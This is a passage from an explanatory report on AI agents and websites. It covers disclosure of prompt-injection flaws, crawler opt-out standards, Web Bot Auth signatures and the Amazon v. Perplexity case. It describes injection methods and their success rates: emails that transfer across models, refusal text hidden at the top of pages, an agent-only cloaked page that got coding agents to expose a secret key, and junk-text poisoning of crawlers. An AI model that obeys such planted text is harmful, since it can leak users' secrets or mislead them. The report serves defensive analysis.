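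The relationship between the parties may have mattered too. Brave competes with Perplexity and benefits when people worry about Comet. It gave Perplexity less than four weeks before publishing, which is short by software industry standards. But Brave also tested Comet repeatedly and found that the first fixes hadn't worked, which Perplexity had little reason to advertise. Two cases are too few to judge how well disclosure works in general, particularly since one concerns a product for companies and the other a new consumer browser.

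Assigning a CVE number to one flaw in Copilot didn't protect it from other injection attacks either. Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft's Security Response Center, discuss an attack that plants a rule in Copilot's memory. The system may later treat that rule as trusted guidance. A defence that only limits what untrusted emails can do won't stop this attack.

### Where injection flaws don't fit

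A disclosure deadline is meant to give the developer time to fix a flaw before the researcher publishes it. But injection defences usually only make an attack less likely to succeed, so the researcher and developer may disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. If a new filter lowers an attack's success rate from 9% to 2%, publishing the attack would still give criminals a method that works one time in fifty. A report could include the success rates before and after the change, and the number of attempts, so that others could judge how much the change helped. To check the result later, they would also need to know whether the developer had replaced the model behind the same product name.

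Models from different companies often share a flaw. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent the attack emails that had worked best against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, to assistants running on other companies' models. The emails succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. If a researcher reports such an attack only to Anthropic and publishes it after Anthropic has responded, OpenAI's and Google's users may have no protection. Telling every developer before publication would be safer, but more people would know about the attack while it still worked.

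There is also no agreement on what counts as a vulnerability. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked to summarize the document should mention the sentence without acting on it, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should send the report. A vulnerability report therefore needs to include not only the planted text but also what the user asked for, which sources the system trusted and what the agent was able to do.

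Companies have turned down reports for this sort of reason. In August 2025 the security company LayerX told Perplexity that a specially prepared link could make Comet misuse a user's data, and Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact. The next month Google declined to fix a way of hiding instructions from people while leaving them readable to Gemini, saying that an attacker would have to trick the user. That can be a fair reason to reject a report about ordinary software, but it is a weaker one for an agent, because the attack misleads the model, often with text the user never sees.

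### Sharing reports and attack data

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, including flaws that transfer between different companies' systems. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

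The legal promise matters because testing an agent can violate its terms of service, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit or a closed account may not report what they find. The coordination centre is the most important part for dealing with injection, and the hardest to build. Someone has to pay for it, decide which companies to warn, and keep the reports from leaking. It would also have to handle reports about many other kinds of flaws, some of which are matters of opinion. The standard form would be easier to introduce, and Chang and colleagues' nine dimensions could supply some of its fields.

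Developers have started to share some information about vulnerabilities and threats. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to do so. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share under it, or how much of that concerns prompt injection.

Gray Swan's competition shows more clearly what companies will accept. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation co-wrote the paper. But each developer received only the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. The British and American government institutes received all the attacks. The public received 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

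This arrangement protects companies from exposing their weaknesses to competitors, but it withholds the most useful attacks from the developers who need them. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with a weak model could therefore learn a lot from Anthropic's data, but Anthropic would learn little in return, and its data would be the most dangerous to leak.

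Sharing a test is easier than sharing attacks. Gray Swan can run its collection against a new model and give the developer a score without disclosing the attacks on a rival's products. By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing such scores. A developer can learn from a score that it has a problem, and customers can roughly compare products, but engineers can't learn from it what to repair. The two government institutes are better placed to help with that, since they hold the full competition data and don't sell a competing agent. They could warn a developer when an attack on another company's model also works on the developer's model.

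## Crawler rules, AI use preferences and websites that fight back

Site operators placed about four fifths of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, and many of these try to stop AI systems from using a page. Publishers can already ask for this with a standard robots.txt file, but a growing number no longer trust it to work.

### The exchange behind robots.txt

*AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) recounts that websites began using robots.txt in 1994 and that it became a formal standard in 2022. The file lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. A recipe site might ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to avoid the whole site, and ask all other crawlers to avoid only its unfinished drafts. Crawlers can ignore these requests and still fetch the pages.

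For years, search engines and websites both had a reason to cooperate. Search engines copied pages without paying, but they sent back visitors who looked at advertisements or bought subscriptions. Even then, some publishers thought this was a bad deal. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recalls that several wanted to keep their stories out of Google News because they expected readers to come to them directly, but readers didn't.

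An AI system can now read a recipe site and tell the user the baking time, so the user doesn't need to visit it. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) cites figures from the analytics company Known Agents showing that bots made around 34% of page views on more than 5,000 randomly selected websites over a recent 90-day period. About 29% of those bots were related to AI. Dow Jones, which owns the Journal, told Deck that bot traffic is growing enormously while fewer people reach news sites through links elsewhere. Known Agents sells tools for controlling bots and Dow Jones sells licences to its content, so both benefit if the problem looks serious.

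It is harder to say how well AI crawlers obey robots.txt. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about 1 billion requests to some 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. A crawler can fetch the file once and then read thousands of pages under its rules, so the low share doesn't necessarily indicate neglect. It amounts to 1.5 million requests, or roughly 1,000 per property per day, which should be plenty. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers then followed the rules in the file.

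*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested this more directly, using rules that ranged from a request to crawl slowly to a ban on all crawling. Under a full ban, an obedient bot requests only robots.txt, so the study measured compliance as the share of each bot's requests that were for that file. Bots complied less often with stricter rules. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied nearly as well as search engine optimisation crawlers, the most obedient group. But the test could only score bots that identify themselves, and Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such rules.

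By October 2026, Fox had found that most programs that fetch pages at a user's request ignore robots.txt. Developers can reasonably argue that the user could open the same page in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt. Publishers can reply that a person using a browser would see the advertisements.

Nearly four in ten of the world's top sites now refuse AI crawlers altogether, according to *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* from Zyte, which sells scraping tools. Dow Jones went further in May 2026 and disallowed every bot that isn't on an approved list. The Wall Street Journal's list has more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. But only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers disallow all bots by default, and robots.txt keeps out only crawlers whose operators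 choose to obey it.

### What publishers want to say about AI

The recipe site's owner may be happy for its pages to appear in search results but not in AI answers. A rule about which pages a crawler may visit can't express this if the same crawler collects pages for both. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, therefore set up the AI Preferences working group, or AIPREF, in 2025.

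The group's September 2026 draft, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories. "AI training" means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model. "AI use" means giving content to such a model as input when the user didn't supply it directly. "Search" means selecting pages and directing users to them, with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but no generated summary. The recipe site could write:

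train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y

A search engine could then show a link to the bread recipe, but its chatbot shouldn't use the page to answer a question about baking times.

Search was difficult to define because search engines use AI models to rank pages, so a publisher that refused all AI processing might disappear from the results. The draft therefore lets a search engine train and run models on the content, provided it uses them only for search in this narrow sense.

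The group has argued even longer about AI use. Publishers want a way to refuse it because an AI answer can replace a visit. Opponents worry that a broad refusal would also cover useful services that nobody has thought of yet. The policy organisation Open Future (2026) described two positions in the 2025 debate over this category as irreconcilable. Paul Keller of Open Future co-edits the draft. The August 2026 draft left AI use out, and the September draft put it back. Both drafts carry a warning that their contents don't reflect a consensus. The group had aimed to have a proposed standard by August, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The group's chair had remarked earlier in the year that little happened between meetings.

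Even a finished standard would not oblige anyone to comply. The draft lets the recipient decide whether to follow a preference, much as Do Not Track did. Some exceptions have good reasons behind them, such as archiving or making a page accessible to a blind reader. But a developer can also ignore the preference because the content is valuable.

### Four rivals agree on training

On October 30, 2026, Anthropic's Kevin Kelley submitted a simpler proposal to the IETF, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. A site adds a group named "__usage_ai-training" to robots.txt, where the name of a crawler would normally go, and lists the pages that developers may or may not use for training (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). It no longer has to write a separate rule for each company. Sasson (2026), in *Google,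 Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that a rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't count, so a site that already bans every bot must still add the new group to express a preference.

Microsoft will start following the signal on February 1, 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date, although Anthropic has begun building support for it. Meta hasn't committed to it.

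It makes sense for developers to promise jointly to respect opt-outs. A developer that did so alone would lose training data that its rivals kept. When four large rivals make the same promise, each gives up much less of an advantage. Search engines made a similar agreement on the "nofollow" tag, except that they gave up nothing they wanted.

Publishers' representatives were more critical. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objected that the companies had backed a draft before the IETF had finished reviewing it, and that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site opts out. Paul Bannister of Raptive called it "window dressing" because the companies hadn't promised to avoid content bought from other scrapers or taken from Common Crawl. According to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 41.3% of the sites it checked already block Common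 Crawl's crawler, but blocking it doesn't affect copies collected earlier.

The proposal also doesn't cover the use of pages to answer questions, which probably loses publishers the most visitors. Some companies are partly filling this gap on their own. Google will apply the training opt-out to Gemini answers that draw on web pages, and Microsoft will also accept a preference about such answers. Google had also begun to let sites opt out of AI search in June, but Southern (2026) notes in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google didn't provide the click data publishers would need to judge whether opting out was worthwhile.

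Developers also have a case for using public pages. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued in 2023 that scraping for AI training was lawful and that researchers, journalists and archivists also depend on the freedom to scrape. It still thought websites should have an easy way to opt out. OpenAI points out that robots.txt can't protect everyone even if every crawler obeys it, because other people quote and repost a writer's work on sites the writer doesn't control.

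### Blocking and charging

Cloudflare can enforce a refusal because it carries a large share of the web's traffic and can stop a crawler before it reaches the site. It first introduced signals similar to AIPREF's for search, AI input and training. Digiday's *Cloudflare updates robots.txt for the AI era* reported that publishers welcomed the extra precision but wanted more enforcement.

On September 15, 2026, Cloudflare began to block training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages that carry advertising. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the default applies to new sites and to free customers who haven't changed their settings. Site owners can still choose to allow these bots. A default like this can change the behaviour of many small sites at once, as happened when hosting companies built in free certificates. Cloudflare also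 plans to pay publishers whose work shapes an AI answer.

Blocking is riskier when one crawler serves several purposes. Fox warns that choosing "Block" for AI training in Cloudflare's settings also stops Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers from indexing the site for search. To avoid this, the publisher has to choose "Disallow AI Training", which is only a request. A company whose search engine sends a site many visitors is therefore harder to refuse than one that only wants training data.

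*Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (Manic, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now also sells a way to charge crawlers. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and others, lets a site link from robots.txt to its licence terms. The terms can set a price per crawler visit or per answer that uses the content. A collective can also negotiate for its members, since a single site has little leverage when a developer that can't reach one recipe site will use another. No major AI developer had agreed to pay through RSL when it launched.

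The IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, also began working on ways for publishers to control and charge for AI access. Leading AI start-ups did not attend an early meeting. Publishers can agree on a format for listing prices without these companies, but they will only be paid if AI companies accept the prices.

| Effort | Who takes part | Main gap | What enforces it |
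|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Most large crawlers | Fetchers acting for a user, and crawlers that hide | Reputation |
| AIPREF | Publishers, search and AI companies, policy groups | No consensus on AI use | Nothing in the standard |
| Shared training opt-out | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Meta, and data from other scrapers | The companies' own promises |
| RSL | Publishers and platforms | Major AI developers at launch | Licences and lawsuits, or a network that blocks crawlers |
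| Cloudflare | Its customers | Crawlers it doesn't recognise | Network blocking |
| IAB Tech Lab | Publishers and advertising companies | AI start-ups absent early on | Contracts, if developers sign them |

Letting websites charge or block AI crawlers could make ranking manipulation easier. A seller that has published ten fake reviews wants AI systems to read them and will never charge for access. If honest reviewers charge or block crawlers, fakes will make up a larger share of the pages still open to a developer that doesn't pay. Publishers have no duty to prevent this by working for free, but the harm falls partly on users, who have no say in the negotiation.

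### Junk text and planted refusals

Some website operators now sabotage crawlers instead of asking them to stay away. Nepenthes, a program released in early 2025, leads a crawler through an endless maze of generated nonsense pages, which wastes its time and may spoil the training data. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth uses the same idea more cautiously, filling its pages with accurate text unrelated to the site.

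Both programs use cloaking, and the nonsense version is an attempt at data poisoning. An operator whose server is strained by unwanted requests may feel entitled to do this because the crawler ignored the rules first. But any damage to the model would affect people who have never heard of the site. A developer can also probably filter out plain gibberish more easily than a believable falsehood.

Other operators plant instructions for the model. Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, tested how well this protects a page that an AI system retrieves for a user. They created ten websites with invented content, such as homepages of people who don't exist, and added two real homepages with the owners' consent. They then put ten queries about each site to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini and ERNIE 4.5 Turbo.

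The researchers describe the site's problem as a contest with the most persistent user:

min over z, max over q, of E[J(r)]

Here z is the text hidden in the page, q is the user's question, r is the model's answer, and J measures how much of the page the answer reveals. The site looks for the z that makes J lowest on average when the user asks the q that reveals most. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can calculate this for that model, so Zhong and colleagues approximated it by having an LLM write the hidden text, testing the text against pushy questions, and having the LLM revise it.

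An ordinary privacy notice had almost no effect. On sites hosted by GitHub, it made GPT-4o mini refuse 10% of the time and the other models never. Hidden text that gave the exact words of a refusal made the models refuse in 70 to 100% of cases. The paper's headline improvement, from 2.5% to 88.6%, matches the average of the four models' results on GitHub. Gemini could read only the two real homepages, so its share of that average is based on very little data.

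Zhong and colleagues also compared the hidden text with robots.txt on several OpenAI models:

| Models | Pages | robots.txt | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Real | 52.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Invented | 0% | 95.1% |
| o3 and o4-mini | Real | 22.7% | 82.5% |
| o3 and o4-mini | Invented | 0% | 61.6% |

These rates are far above the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for ordinary web injections on plain text, but Zhong and colleagues refined their instructions and put them at the top of the page. Success fell to 15–25% when the instructions were in the middle of the page and to 5–10% when they were at the bottom. The models tested are also old by now. A news publisher would also have a problem that an invented person doesn't, because a model that refuses to use one report of an election can usually find another.

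### A safer model also ignores the refusal

Zhong and colleagues treat the LLM as the attacker and the website as the victim. A security engineer at an AI company would probably reverse the roles. In one test, users told the model to ignore the site's policy after it refused a request, and GPT-4o kept refusing in only 34.5% of cases on GitHub. The researchers then repeated the rules in the hidden text and added phrases such as "No exceptions are permitted", which raised GPT-4o's refusal rate above 90%. The page now had more authority over the model than the user did, which is what developers are trying to prevent.

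The same technique can serve worse purposes. Zhong and colleagues got models to reveal only selected facts from a page. A manufacturer could use this to keep a model from mentioning that its dehumidifier is loud. The researchers also got models to send users to a different address, which could be a publisher's own site or a fraudster's fake login page.

If a developer trained a model to obey copyright notices and ignore all other commands, manipulators would write their commands as copyright notices. For example, a shop might claim that, for legal reasons, AI systems may not quote its negative reviews. The model can't easily tell whether the person who wrote the notice owns the content, or whether a law supports the notice.

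Using these instructions may also hurt honest publishers. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing's guidelines for websites now have a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, which covers attempts to interfere with the models behind Bing and Copilot. An automated filter could misclassify a publisher's refusal as spam if it is hidden in white text.

As a compromise, the model could tell the user that the publisher doesn't want AI systems to summarise the page, offer a link, and leave the choice to the user. A false notice would then do less harm, because the user would know about the notice. The publisher would still depend on the user's goodwill, and many users would presumably ask for the summary anyway.

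A better option is to keep a publisher's refusal out of the text that the model reads. Ordinary software can check robots.txt or an AIPREF preference before it passes a page to the model, and discard the page if the publisher has refused. The model can then ignore every command in the pages it does receive. The signal is also hard to abuse, because it can only express yes or no and so can't send anyone to a fake login page. A dishonest shop could use it to withhold its own pages from AI answers, but not to change what those answers take from other sites.

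If developers reliably followed crawler rules and AI use preferences, including when a user asks for a page, publishers would have little reason to plant hidden instructions that tell models to refuse. Most tools that fetch pages at a user's request don't currently check these signals, so a publisher that removes its hidden instructions has to trust that they will. The publisher can look in its server logs to see whether a crawler fetched a forbidden page. But if the crawler was allowed to fetch the page for search, the publisher can't tell from the logs whether the developer also used it to train a model.

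## Should agents identify themselves to websites?

Server logs help a publisher only when visitors identify themselves honestly. Any program can call itself GPTBot, and an agent that works inside a person's browser can pass for that person. Several large companies have begun to support a more reliable form of identification, but a dishonest site could use it to choose which visitors to attack.

### Why sites block agents

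The shop where Maria's agent orders printer ink has reasons to treat a customer, a crawler and an agent differently. It may want to slow a crawler that copies the whole catalogue. It may welcome an agent that buys ink, but want Maria herself to confirm a new delivery address. IETF's *WG Action*, which announced a working group on the subject, adds that the operators of sites and bots both want protection from impersonators.

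Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, cite reports that bots make up about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and, by Cloudflare's count, more than half of traffic overall.

The usual ways of recognising agents work poorly. Software visiting a website identifies itself with a line of text called the user-agent string, which anyone can copy. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses may have a bad reputation because of an earlier tenant. An agent could use a password agreed with each site, but arranging this with millions of sites would be impractical.

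Many sites block anything that looks automated or make it solve a CAPTCHA. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* points out that this also shuts out useful programs, such as accessibility tools. A travel site's operator might want to let agents check which seats are free but require a person's approval before they buy one. Without a standard way to express that rule, the operator has to block every agent or build a login system for programs.

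### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth replaces the visitor's claim about itself with a cryptographic signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Suppose the company behind Maria's agent owns the domain agent.example. It creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one at a fixed address on that domain.

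When the agent requests the shop's ink page, it uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the shop's domain or the page's full address, the location of the public key, the time of signing and an expiry time. The agent sends the signature with its request, along with the public key's location and a list of what the signature covers.

The shop, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key from agent.example over HTTPS and checks the signature. It can store the key instead of fetching it again for every page. The shop then decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or turn it away.

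Sometimes a site can't complete the check on a request, for instance because agent.example is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep such requests separate from those with a false signature. They also warn that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender, who may be a person or a program.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at agent.example signed the text. It doesn't show that the agent is honest or that Maria asked it to buy anything. A malicious operator can sign every request correctly and move to a new domain when sites block the old one, as spammers do with authenticated email.

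If a signature covers only the shop's domain and the key's location, anyone who obtains it can also attach it to a different request to that shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, which leaves plenty of time for misuse. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends about one minute. Agents can also limit reuse by signing the exact page and type of request. If a thief gets the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its site, but other sites may accept the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies.

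### Adoption ahead of the standard

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The working group originally planned to submit its specifications for approval by April 30, 2026, but it adopted its first draft only in September. Its members also disagree about the approach. For a July meeting, the IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes on Web Bot Auth and another 40 on the rival proposal by Rescorla and Barnes.

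Companies have already started using signatures to identify agents. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI as signing its agent's requests in production, while Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the websites they serve. Amazon's cloud business offers developers a browser for agents that signs requests by default, and its web firewall has checked signatures since November 2025, as AWS (2025) announced. CHEQ, a security company, reports that Shopify gives authenticated bots higher rate limits.

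Google signs only some of its agent's requests. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google advises sites to keep checking internet addresses and user-agent strings as well. None of these announcements gives the share of agent traffic that is signed, which would measure adoption better than a list of large companies.

Still, the proposal has a good chance of avoiding the deadlock that stopped DANE, where browsers and websites each waited for the other to adopt it. A few security companies can check signatures for many sites, so a developer gets some benefit from signing before most website operators have heard of the system.

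AWS's firewall automatically lets verified AI agents through, which adds an immediate reward for identifying them. This default seems too permissive, since an attacker can publish a key as easily as anyone else. Akamai lets its customers choose whether to allow, delay, challenge or block a verified bot, which fits better because a signature doesn't prove that a bot is harmless.

### What a permission manifest can express

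A site that recognises an agent still has to tell it the rules. The site would put them in the proposed manifest, a file called agent-permissions.json at a standard address. A page can also link to its own version, so a shop could have stricter rules at the checkout than in the catalogue.

Some rules in the file apply to particular parts of a page, such as a button or a link. A forum might let agents click "Post" up to ten times an hour and require a person's approval before they follow any link. Other rules are guidelines in ordinary language, such as a request to add "_bot" to the username of any account the agent creates. The site can also point agents to an API, an interface made for programs, so they don't have to click through pages meant for people.

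Agents would follow the manifest voluntarily, as crawlers do with robots.txt. The proposal acknowledges that some won't, and recommends that sites concentrate on blocking those. Signatures would help because a forum could use them to count how often each company's agents click "Post" and block any company that exceeds the limit.

However, the guidelines in ordinary language give websites a new way to manipulate models. A dishonest shop could write that agents must add an extended warranty to every order, and a model that trusts the manifest might comply. Qian and colleagues found a similar weakness in llms.txt files, where misleading prose influenced a model but bare links did not.

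Rules about buttons and links are safer because ordinary software can enforce them without showing them to the model. A shop could still abuse such rules by forbidding agents to open its one-star reviews. An agent that obeyed should at least tell Maria that it had not read those reviews.

### A page that only agents see

Identification helps an honest shop trace manipulation of agents. Suppose 200 customers' delivery addresses change in one afternoon. If the requests are signed, the shop can see that they all came from one company's agent, warn the company, and look for the review that manipulated the agent.

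A hostile site can use the same signature to recognize agents and send planted instructions only to them, a form of cloaking. Franklin and colleagues warn of such tailored pages in *AI Agent Traps*. The signature makes tailoring easier because it names the company behind the agent, so a manipulator with one attack that works on OpenAI's models and another that works on Google's would know which to use.

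Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, showed that this kind of cloaking can work. He built a small internal website with technical documentation and a script that recognised AI agents. People saw the documentation, while agents saw a page with instructions to first prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. He then sent Cursor, a programming tool, to the site with three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the attack succeeded with all three.

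This was a demonstration on one site with one tool, and Zychlinski doesn't report how many times he ran it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse such a request. The experiment also can't show how often real websites do this. But the script could recognise the agents without their signing anything. Websites can often detect agents from traces of the software that controls the browser, or because they fill in a form instantly.

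Refusing to sign therefore does little to protect an agent that is already easy to recognise, but signing adds more risk for one that would otherwise look like an ordinary customer.

### Catching a site that cloaks

Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their technical details to blend in with human visitors. This makes cloaking harder, but to an honest shop it would look like an attempt to get around its rules. If most agents did it, shops would have more reason to block suspicious visitors, including some real customers.

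A developer could instead sign most visits and check a small sample. For these, it would fetch the same page again without a signature, from an ordinary-looking browser, and compare the two versions. Suppose it checks one visit in 100, chosen at random, and a site cloaks every time. The chance of catching the site within n visits is

1 − 0.99^n

The chance of catching the site is then 63% after 100 visits and 95% after 300. If the site recognises half of the checks and answers them with the same page it showed the agent, the chance falls to 39% and 78%. Many agents would have read the planted text before a check exposed it, so sampling is better at ending a long campaign than at protecting its first victims. It would probably miss a site that targets only a handful of people.

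A checker comparing the pages would also have to look for differences that matter, such as a new instruction or a missing fee. Prices and advertisements change between visits, and a shop may have a good reason to send agents a simpler page. Meunier and Major's draft lists different content for bots among the uses of Web Bot Auth. The checker couldn't compare pages inside Maria's account, because they have no public version, and it wouldn't detect a fake review that the shop shows to everyone.

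Zychlinski also proposes decoy agents, which visit suspicious sites and raise an alarm when a site asks for something it shouldn't. But if a site attacks only agents with OpenAI's signature, an outside researcher's decoy won't detect the attack. Only someone with OpenAI's private key can produce that signature, so OpenAI would have to run the decoys itself or sign requests for researchers.

If sites began to demand signatures from every program, outsiders would find it harder to check what those sites show anonymous visitors. At a November meeting in Montréal, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation that wants to check the prices an anonymous shopper would see, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). If the organisation's program has to identify itself, the shop can show it better prices. The requirement would also make it harder to check for cloaking, because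 automated checkers could no longer see what a site shows unsigned visitors.

Rescorla and Barnes offer a partial solution. In their system, a bot's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might confirm that the operator is a real company or charge it $100. The bot can then prove to a site that it has the anchor's approval without revealing which bot it is. The site can still limit how many requests each bot makes.

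A manipulator could no longer single out one company's agents by their credentials, although other technical traces might still identify them. Depending on how the anchors work, a site might still be able to send all approved bots a different page from the one people see. However, an honest shop couldn't block one misbehaving bot by name or trace its actions, and would have to rely on the anchor to deal with it.

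### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity have fought in court over an agent that did not identify itself. The agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. According to the appeals court, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

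According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Perplexity had little to gain from identifying the assistant, because Amazon offered nothing in return.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Perplexity's customers had agreed to let its assistant into their Amazon accounts, so the dispute was over whether Amazon had to agree as well.

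In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of such accounts and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order while it considered the case.

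In its appeal brief, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The judges seemed less certain at the hearing in June. Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung suggesting that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Another judge observed that Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind.

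On August 4, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the user "accessed" Amazon's computers and Perplexity did not, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The lawyer McCarthy, who had earlier called the district court's decision "shockingly poor," read the new ruling as agreement in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

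Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no general rule for AI agents. Comet runs on the user's own computer, which may matter. An agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers would fit Judge Tung's key analogy better, and a court might treat it differently.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court rejected the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit is back in the district court without the injunction, so Comet may shop on Amazon in the meantime. The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to let Comet in, so Amazon can still try to detect and block it by technical means.

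### User choice and new gatekeepers

Judge Milan Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Perplexity's supporters see an agent as much like a browser or a screen reader, which people don't usually ask a shop's permission to use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws. At the Montréal meeting, Eric Rescorla argued that the internet is for its users, and that a system for identifying bots must not end anonymous browsing.

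The comparison with a browser has limits, because an agent can visit far more pages than a person and a stranger's review can hijack it. A shop has good reason to protect itself and its customers, but it can do some of this without knowing what software they use. For example, it can limit how fast any account places orders and confirm changes of address with the customer. Safety is probably not Amazon's only concern, since it also sells advertising on its shopping pages and an agent has little reason to look at ads.

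Identification could also favour large companies. Any developer can publish a key for free, but a site has no reason to trust a domain it has never seen. Mark Nottingham warned in Montréal that bots would build up reputations over time, which could concentrate the market in a few of them. Gillmor feared that if sites and evasive bots kept fighting anyway, the main effect of identification would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity was a good guide to behaviour. So many participants objected that one of the chairs, David Schinazi, conceded that the group had perhaps moved too quickly.

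Security companies could gain power as well. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon check signatures for other businesses, and many small sites will keep their default settings. A Cloudflare engineer also co-wrote the draft. These companies' involvement has made rapid adoption possible, but an agent that one of them distrusts could lose access to thousands of sites whose owners never considered whether to block it. The anonymous system wouldn't remove this problem. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that it works most simply with a small number of anchors, in which case a few organisations would decide which bots to approve.

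As a compromise, agents could sign requests inside a customer's account and read public pages without a signature. The shop already knows who Maria is once her agent has logged in, so she gives up little privacy, and the shop can trace a harmful order to the agent that placed it. Unfamiliar websites, where the risk of cloaking is greater, wouldn't receive a signature. Web Bot Auth allows this because agents can choose when to sign. But if a firewall admits signed agents automatically and blocks other programs, developers will have a strong reason to sign everywhere.

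## Propaganda networks aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian news sites named after the Russian word for "truth". Its pages are public, but hardly anyone reads them, and many researchers think they are meant mainly for chatbots.

### Who runs the network, and for whom

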